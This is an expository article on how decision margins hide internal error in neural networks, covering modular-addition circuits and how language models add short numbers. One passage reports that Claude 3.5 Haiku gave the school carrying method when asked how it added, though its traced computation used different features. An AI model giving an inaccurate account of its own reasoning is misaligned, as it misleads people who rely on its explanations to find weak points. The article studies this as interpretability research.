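# Correct answers from approximate internal algorithms, and what output tests miss

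## What a decision margin is and how it hides internal error

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on a set of examples, and nobody writes down the procedure that results. A trained network that answers correctly may have carried out an exact procedure, or it may have computed values that were only close to the right ones. Close values can be enough because the network's last step is to choose the highest-scoring candidate, and the right candidate can score highest even if every score is somewhat off. An approximate algorithm is a procedure whose intermediate values are only near the exact ones, or whose rules hold only for some inputs. Some approximate algorithms are entirely dependable, but others fail on inputs that nobody thought to try.

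### From input to answer

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The final list at any position is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and every layer's addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of networks, that this helps analysis because researchers can split the sum into the contributions of single components.

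At the end, the network multiplies the final list by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula can convert logits into probabilities (candidate k gets exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all candidates j), but it never changes their order. Under greedy decoding, the simplest way of choosing, the program takes the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. An image classifier with ten categories finishes in the same way, but with ten logits instead of many thousands. Only the differences between logits affect the result, so adding 10 to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor which candidate ranks first.

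Output-only evaluation scores a model by its answers alone, so it records only which candidate came first. A margin of 8 and a margin of 0.01 count the same. This can make a model look worse than its scores warrant. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a language model judged whether conclusions followed logically, and its stated answers suggested no understanding. Yet the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above sabotaged ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The stated answers missed this distinction because the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

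More often, the worry is the opposite, that answers look steadier than the scores that determine them. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed models that answer questions about images. Compression flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers, but it could still shift the yes and no scores towards those the model produces when an average replaces the actual picture, with little effect on accuracy.

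### The margin and the 2e bound

The decision margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones:

m = z(correct) − max z(wrong)

The decision margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers, so it is positive when the network answers correctly. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and describes answers with a small positive margin as correct but fragile. Several other studies use the gap between the two highest logits, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The two measures are equal when the network's answer is correct.

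How much error can a margin absorb? Let z stand for the logits that an exact computation would give and z′ for the ones the network actually produces, and suppose that no logit is off by more than e. The correct answer's logit can then fall by at most e, so z′(correct) ≥ z(correct) − e. Each wrong answer's logit can rise by at most e, so the highest of them ends up no higher than max z(wrong) + e. Subtracting the second from the first gives

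m′ ≥ m − 2e.

If error changes each score by at most e, the margin m between the two highest scores falls by at most 2e, because the highest score may drop by e while the second-highest rises by e. The answer therefore stays the same whenever m is greater than 2e.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Errors that push the leader and the rival in the same direction largely cancel, so an answer with a margin well under 2e may stay the same. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same limit for the gap between the top two logits and uses it to identify predictions that could change. Some of those predictions do not change, and some change from wrong to right.

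The e in the bound is an error in the logits, and an error in the activations need not produce a logit error of the same size. Ignoring a rescaling step, an error d in the final list of activations changes the difference between two candidates' logits by (w₁ − w₂)·d, where w₁ and w₂ are the candidates' rows in the last matrix. A small error along w₁ − w₂ can therefore change which candidate has the higher logit, even when a much larger error that has the same dot product with both rows would not.

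For example, two additions each have three candidate answers: the correct sum, the sum minus one and the sum plus one. In both, the same error lowers the correct sum's logit by 0.5, raises the logit of the sum minus one by 0.5, and raises the logit of the sum plus one by 0.2, so e is 0.5 and 2e is 1.

| Item | Correct | One too low | One too high | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 15, exact logits | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
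| 27 + 15, with error | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 38 + 46, exact logits | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 38 + 46, with error | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The network still answers 42 to 27 + 15, as the bound guarantees for a margin of 2.5, but it now answers 83 to 38 + 46. If the error had instead raised the two leading logits by 0.5 each, the margin on 38 + 46 would have stayed at 0.6 and the network would still have answered 84. The network would get full marks on a test that contained only items like 27 + 15.

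### What a correct answer can conceal

Rounding works the same way. Suppose one program divides multiples of three by three exactly, while another multiplies them by 0.33 and rounds to the nearest whole number. For an input n, the product is too low by n/300, and rounding removes this error as long as it is less than one half, which means for n below 150. The second program turns 99 into 32.67 and correctly answers 33, but it turns 153 into 50.49 and answers 50 instead of 51.

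Rounding chooses the whole number with the highest score, if each number's score is minus its distance from the computed value. After exact division, the right answer scores 0 and its nearest neighbours score −1, so the margin is 1. An error of size d lowers the right answer's score to −d and raises one neighbour's to −(1 − d). The margin is then 1 − 2d, the smallest the bound allows. For the input 99 the margin is 0.34. For 147 it is only 0.02, but the answer is still correct. For 153 it is −0.02, and the answer is wrong.

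Now test both versions on the multiples of three up to 99. Both get everything right, and a perfect score here is compatible with three different situations:

- The program divides exactly.
- The program multiplies by 0.33, and no input above 99 can ever occur. The approximation is safe on every permitted input, and there is nothing to repair.
- The program multiplies by 0.33, and users may enter numbers up to 1,000. The approximation is safe only on the inputs tested.

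The two approximate programs have identical code but must handle different ranges of inputs. Correct answers below 100 will not reveal this difference, no matter how many there are.

Much reliable engineering is approximate. Calculators store one third as a finite string of digits, and engineers design bridges with a rounded value of π. These approximations are safe because engineers know how large the error can get and allow for more than that. The equivalent for a network would be an upper bound on e and a lower bound on the margin, both valid for every permitted input. Researchers usually have neither bound, though small networks trained on arithmetic are an exception.

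Language models depend on approximate arithmetic too. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers varies with its workload. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the highest logit usually stays highest anyway. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the next tokens a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose when it ran on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 points, and in all 62 cases the gap between the two highest logits had been below 0.05. The gap was that small at 1,405 points, so most choices stayed the same even there. Repeating the one-at-a-time runs changed nothing, which rules out ordinary run-to-run variation.

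They also varied the number format, which changes the size of the error while the model and the texts stay the same:

| Format | Bits for the digits | Shift in the gap, 99.9th percentile | Changed choices out of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.375 | 320 |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set their safety threshold at twice that 99.9th percentile, following the argument behind the 2e bound. The doubling is more cautious than necessary, because they measured the shift in the gap itself, which already includes the movement of both logits. But the threshold is not a strict guarantee, because the percentile leaves out one case in a thousand. *MarginGate* (2026), a system that rechecks a model's closest choices, uses twice the largest measured logit shift only as a starting range for trials, and one of its models needed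 a larger threshold than the others. A different set of prompts may produce a larger error than the largest one measured.

In the same measurements, batching in bfloat16 is an approximation that would have looked exact to anyone who tested only 512-token texts. At that length, it changed none of the gaps at any of the three batch sizes tried, but with 384-token texts in batches of 8, it changed 53.5% of the gaps.

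One changed token can matter more than these small rates suggest, because the model continues from whatever it has already written. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a cascade in which the two texts diverge after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the two leading tokens often have nearly equal probabilities in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

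Coarser rounding makes larger errors, and an average score can miss those as well. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with few bits, often four. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models, which score pairs of responses so that another program can pick the better one. One model's accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin smaller than two standard deviations of the noise that quantization added. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already reported that answers tend to change where the top margin is low. A tester who can see the logits could record each answer's margin as well as whether it was correct.

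### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution inputs are of the same kind as the training data. Off-distribution inputs differ from it, for example because they are longer, cover another subject, or were chosen to make the model fail. Most test sets are in-distribution because their makers set aside part of the same data. An off-distribution input may still be permitted. If the division program's examples are all below 100 and its users may enter anything up to 1,000, then 153 is off-distribution but permitted. In-distribution inputs aren't automatically safe either, because a sample can miss the few with thin margins.

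A model can also score well on familiar inputs by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but isn't the intended algorithm. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with the same input-output behaviour may use radically different computations, one robust and the other brittle. To tell them apart before a failure, researchers need some knowledge of the mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that causes an output. They often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that carries out a given task, and they have three basic tools for finding one.

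A probe is a small model, often a single linear formula, that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. In a network that adds numbers, the quantity might be a running total. If the probe reads it accurately on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the correlational nature of this evidence among the main criticisms of the method.

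To ablate a component, researchers disable it and compare the network's performance with and without it. They do this by replacing the component's activations with zeros or an average value. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zeros can cause disruptions that never arise in normal operation. The drop in performance may then be weak evidence of what the component does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that reduces performance least.

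*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) reports that a model's middle layers often favoured the wrong answer before later layers corrected it. Ablating the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on 278 negation items only from 0.98 to 0.95. But answers flipped on 11.0% of the items (about ten) in the third where the middle layers had most strongly favoured the wrong answer, and on none in the third where they had favoured it least. On a second task, working out who did what to whom, the gap was wider, at 29.3% against 3.4%.

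Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input and checks whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the experimenter runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model normally completes with "Rome", with one activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to shift the answer; if nothing happens, the relevant information is elsewhere. Researchers commonly record the change in a difference between logits, since a patch can change the logits a lot without changing the top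 answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input for these experiments push the model off-distribution, into behaviour it would not otherwise show, which could make the conclusions unreliable.

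## Modular addition, where the approximation and its margin can be calculated

Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after division by n. On a clock, for example, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. The two inputs and the answer are all whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, so a network built for the task has n logits, and there are only n² possible questions. Researchers like the task because they can test every question and can also, with some work, determine the network's procedure from its weights. That procedure is approximate, and a short formula gives its margin.

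### Adding by turning round a circle

The numbers 0 to n − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/n. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for (a + b) mod n, because a full turn leads back to the start. The numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps, with a at the angle 2πfa/n for some whole number f. The cosine and sine of that angle complete f waves as a runs from 0 to n, so f is called the frequency.

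Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that they had trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It has four steps:

1. The network converts a and b into cosines and sines at a handful of frequencies.
2. It multiplies these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine.
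3. For each candidate answer k it computes cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), which equals 1 when k is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the total is the logit of k.

This became known as the clock algorithm. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. The other 5% was mostly noise, but the network still answered correctly. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted cosines, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

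### The margin formula, worked for n = 12

If every wave has the same height, the logit of candidate k is

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over the frequencies f.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use this formula as their model of a trained network. The score depends only on how far k is from the correct answer, so one short table covers all 144 sums modulo 12:

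| Distance of k from the correct answer | f = 1 | f = 5 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With f = 1 alone, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the correct answer's two neighbours, and the margin is 1 − 0.866 = 0.134. Adding f = 5 reduces the neighbours' scores to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now two places away with a score of 1, so the margin is 2 − 1 = 1.

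If each logit can be off by as much as e = 0.1, an answer is certain to survive only if its margin exceeds 2e = 0.2. The single wave's margin is too small. For 8 + 7, the logit of 3 could drop to 0.9 while that of 4 rises to 0.966, and the network would answer 4. With both waves, the logit of 3 is at least 1.9 and any other logit is at most 1.1, so the answer is still 3. The second wave doubled the correct score and also raised the margin from 13% of that score to 50%, so the doubling alone doesn't explain the improvement.

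The choice of frequencies matters as well as their number. Frequency 11 produces exactly the same cosines as frequency 1, so adding it would double all the scores without increasing the correct answer's relative margin over its neighbours. Frequency 2 alone gives the correct answer and the one six places away the same score of 1.

The margin from a single wave shrinks as n grows. If f and n have no common factor, the margin is 1 − cos(2π/n), which is roughly 20/n² for large n and 0.0015 at n = 113. Nanda and colleagues show how the other waves help. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to a wrong answer eight places from the correct one, but frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990.

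### The pizza circuit and its weak inputs

Multiplying two inputs together is awkward for some network designs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a transformer whose attention, the part that normally mixes information from different positions in varying proportions, was fixed to mix them equally. It could only average the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, in the direction of half the combined angle or exactly opposite, and later neurons double that angle to recover the sum. Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Each of its waves contributes

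|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks that score by an amount that depends on the inputs, so the margin varies from sum to sum. On a 12-hour circle with f = 1, the points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The first factor is then zero, and all twelve answers to 1 + 7 tie. Zhong and colleagues used n = 59. Because 59 is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but for the most nearly opposite pairs the margin is still less than 3% of the wave's full margin.

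In experiments, the pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly when cut down to one circle, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the other circles can compensate.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that most neurons in their pizza networks also carried a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together, and this second wave provides a further correction by adding to the correct answer's score just where the main wave fades. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar companion circles but thought they played little part in the final predictions. Yip and colleagues' measurements suggest that the doubled waves do matter, since the plain clock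 formula explained 98% of the variation in their main network's logits and the pizza formula only 86%.

They also measured the error in the angle-doubling step. An exact version would compute the area under a curve, but the network adds up a limited number of rectangles, one per neuron. For the four main frequencies, the total differed from the true area by 3% to 5% on average, yet the network answered all 3,481 sums modulo 59 correctly. More neurons should make the estimate more accurate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised network whose neurons carry waves with random starting points. In that network, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

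Later work reports a smaller difference between the two circuits. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original networks of Zhong and colleagues and found that the supposed clock network also averages its inputs inside the circle. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

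### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as versions of a single method. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Because 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 share no divisor other than 1, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. The sum 8 + 7 leaves remainders 0 and 3. The first remainder narrows the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second narrows it to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer is 3.

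Waves can do the same thing. Modulo 12, a wave of frequency 4 gives the top score to every number in the first list, and a wave of frequency 3 does so for the second. Only the correct answer gets the top score from both. The margin is 1, the same as for frequencies 1 and 5.

Frequencies 1 and 5 don't sort the numbers into such exact lists. For the sum 8 + 7, the wave with f = 1 gives its highest score to 3, then smaller positive scores to 2 and 4, and smaller still to 1 and 5. The wave with f = 5 also scores 3 highest, followed by 8 and 10, then 1 and 5. McCracken and colleagues call these graded lists approximate cosets (a coset is an exact list, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9). Both lists contain 1, 3 and 5, so their overlap alone doesn't determine the answer. The network picks 3 because its total score is highest, and how much error that answer can withstand depends on how far its total exceeds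 the others.

This approximate version also works when n is prime and has no factors to exploit. In 100,000 training runs, McCracken and colleagues found that networks chose frequencies about equally often whether n was 89, which is prime, or 91, which is 7 × 13. But for n = 66, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact lists. The researchers also tested the wave description by replacing neurons with fitted waves in simple feed-forward networks and in transformers of one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training settings, though later transformer layers needed a more complicated combination of waves than the first layer.

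### How many frequencies are enough

A network doesn't need carefully chosen frequencies if it has enough of them. Theorem 4.7 of McCracken and colleagues estimates how many. Let F be the number of frequencies, drawn at random, and choose a probability of success ρ and a fraction δ, both between 0 and 1. If

F > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

then with probability at least ρ the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δF.

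For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 12.67/2.45, or 5.18, so six frequencies suffice. The margin is then above 0.6, and the answer stays correct even if every logit is off by up to 0.3. Because n enters only through its logarithm, a modulus ten times larger needs about two more frequencies.

The theorem assumes that each neuron carries one frequency, that the waves all have the same height and peak at the correct answer, and that the frequencies are random. The derivation also takes shortcuts, and McCracken and colleagues describe the result as a heuristic. One shortcut replaces the cosine with a parabola, which falls faster and so overstates the gap between correct and wrong answers. Others are conservative. In the example above, the chance that six random frequencies miss the 0.6 margin is about 1%, well below the 10% allowed.

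McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in networks trained on moduli from single digits to several thousand, and report that logarithmic curves fit the counts, as predicted, with a very high R² (the share of variation that a curve explains). This supports the predicted rate of growth more than any particular count. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes F > ln n. For n near 90 this gives 4.5, which matches what they found, but they say it is unclear which values of ρ and δ best describe a real network. Wider and deeper networks also learned fewer frequencies.

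### The largest possible margin

A network can have enough frequencies for a safe margin but too few for the largest possible one. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out what the largest margin requires. They maximize the smallest decision margin over all n² sums while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. Without that constraint there would be no largest margin, because in their networks doubling every weight multiplies every logit, and so every margin, by eight.

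They prove that for a prime n greater than 2 the largest such margin is √(2/27) / (√n · (n − 1)). In every network that reaches it, each neuron uses a single frequency, and each of the (n − 1)/2 distinct frequencies appears in at least one neuron. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(n − 1) neurons that square their inputs, and it assumes a particular way of measuring the size of the weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers, with a minimum width that grows quickly with how many numbers are summed.

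The formula for h(k) shows why using every frequency helps. For a prime n, the full set of waves gives every wrong answer the same score, −0.5, so no rival stands out. The table compares three sets of equally high waves for n = 113:

| Frequencies | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Margin | Margin as a share of the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
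| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 48% |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 | 101% |

The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found give about half the proportional margin of the full set. Morwani and colleagues showed that training with a small penalty on large weights brings their type of network close to the theoretical maximum margin. Most of the other networks described here use only a handful of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that feed-forward networks switch from all the frequencies to a few when given a second hidden layer or a trainable table for converting the inputs, but could not explain why.

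### What testing every sum settles

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so we can test a network on all of them. If it answers them all correctly, it has no unseen input on which to fail, however rough its internal arithmetic. The pizza network answers every sum correctly despite its 3% to 5% internal error.

The test doesn't measure how much disturbance the network can tolerate. Both procedures for n = 12 score 144 out of 144, but an error of 0.1 per logit can cause wrong answers only in the one with a single wave. A clock with equal waves has the same margin on every sum, so an error size that is safe for one sum is safe for all of them. For a pizza circuit, the nearly opposite pairs are the ones to check.

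McCracken and colleagues directly tested the tolerance of a network that adds modulo 91. They multiplied the weights of all the neurons sharing a frequency by random factors, typically between 0.8 and 1.25, and the loss stayed stable. This is a wide tolerance, but they report it for only one network.

Exhaustive testing is possible here because there are only n² pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues could also bound the error of the angle-doubling step from the weights, without running every sum. A language model accepts too many inputs to list, even when the arithmetic is similar. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), for example, describes research in which Llama-3.1-8B reused one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

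## How language models add short numbers in one pass

When a language model answers 36 + 59 with "95" and no written working, it has to compute the sum in one pass through its layers, without writing down the carried 1. Many models also have a single token for each short number (Llama 3 has one for every number from 0 to 999), so they have to produce both digits of 95 at once. The logit of 95 has to be higher than those of 85, 94 and every other candidate.

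Language models of modest size add short numbers well but not perfectly. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Researchers have proposed four main accounts of how such models add: a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit, a rotation along a helix, many neurons that each apply a simple rule, and a separate circuit for each digit.

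### A rough size and an exact last digit

The first account is of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. The substitute consists of features, units that each become active for a recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another as the model went from the prompt "36+59=" to its answer.

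Two groups of features worked in parallel. In the first, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activated a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature for that pair of endings, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The second group works like a lookup in a memorised addition table.

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum ends in 5 and the rough estimate puts it between 88 and 97, the answer can only be 95. A range of 84 to 103 is too wide, because it contains both 85 and 95. A range of 82 to 91 is narrow enough but too low. It contains only 85, so the answer is ten too low even though its last digit is right.

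This works like rounding to the nearest whole number, except that the candidates are ten apart. The decision margin is therefore 10 − 2d instead of 1 − 2d, where d is the error in the estimate. If the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 92 is off by 3 and the margin is 4. An estimate of 89 is off by 6, so the margin is −2 and the answer is 85. With the exact last digit, the estimate can be off by almost 5, ten times the error that ordinary rounding allows.

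The intermediate lookup step is necessary because a feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two separate numbers. A feature becomes active when its input passes a threshold, and here that input would be one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" became active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so they have the same combined total. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then also activate the feature, although their sums are 4 and 6.

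To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit route, left the size route mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, which doesn't fit that pattern, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Both wrong answers kept the 9 in the tens place. An estimate of 92 alone wouldn't explain 98, since 88 is closer to 92. The model also had features of intermediate precision, and some for sums that begin with particular digits, which may have kept the tens digit in place.

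The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two nines, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This account leaves a sizeable part of the computation unexplained. On ordinary text, the largest set of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22%. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects which numbers to combine.

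### How the model described its own method

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when they traced the computation behind that 95, they found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, so its explanation need not match its method. Someone looking for weak points based on the explanation would test sums with difficult carries, whereas someone working from the traced mechanism would test sums for which the rough estimate might be off by more than 5. This one well-documented case doesn't establish how often models describe their own methods incorrectly.

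### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, they found that the activations for a number a roughly fit a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, and T is the period, or how far one counts before returning to the same point. Combining a circle with a straight line makes a helix, and adding two numbers means rotating along it, as in the clock circuits of small networks.

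To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the model combines 0.6 of a turn with 0.9 of a turn. The total is 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn. The short periods therefore determine the last digit, while the long period and the straight line indicate the size of the sum.

The score formula for modular addition shows which wrong answers come closest. If all four waves had the same height, the candidates would score as follows:

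| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 1.492 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.951 | −0.049 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |

The logits for 94 and 96 are far below the logit for 95, but those for 85 and 105 are only 0.191 below it. An error of 0.1 in each logit could therefore change the answer from 95 to 85, but not to 94. These figures are only illustrative, because real models don't give every wave the same height and the straight-line part helps too.

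GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of ten and also slope downwards as the candidate answers get larger, which favours the answer that is ten too low over the one that is ten too high. They had first suspected missed carries, but last digits that require a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were ten too low than among the other mistakes.

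"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by activation patching. While GPT-J worked on a different sum, the paper inserted the fitted helix for the original first number and measured how far the original answer's logit rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations, so the helix's nine numbers recovered about 86% of the effect. A general-purpose compression of the activations to nine numbers raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09.

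The rest of the circuit is less certain. Attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1% of the neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward layers) and fixed the rest at their averages, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance. How the layers combine two helices into one is still unknown. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

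Another of their experiments suggests why a model would use circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error leads to the wrong one, whereas the short-period circles place them far apart.

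### Neurons that each apply a simple rule

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons activate when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a particular number leaves a certain remainder. For 36 + 59, a rule for sums in the nineties and a rule for sums ending in 5 would each raise the logit of 95 a little, and the model would output 95 because more rules raise its logit than that of any other number.

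The researchers first located the circuit by patching, using 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations. They scored it by holding everything outside the circuit at its average and comparing the correct answer's logit with the highest logit. By this measure, the circuit in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The model had answered all the prompts correctly, so this figure doesn't cover its mistakes. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule the researchers had defined.

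Disabling all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered many prompts correctly because several unrelated rules support each answer. Disabling neurons from all the rules relevant to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from irrelevant rules.

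Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant rule neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. Instead, the neurons gave slightly less total support, on average, to the correct answer's logit. Some neurons failed to activate on prompts that fitted their rule, and others supported the right number only weakly. The 9% of neurons without a recognised rule remain unexplained, and the researchers acknowledge that their categories reflect what people find easy to identify.

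### One circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) present a more orderly picture of addition in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They looked for neurons that respond to the digits in a single column. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that handles units should respond similarly to all three.

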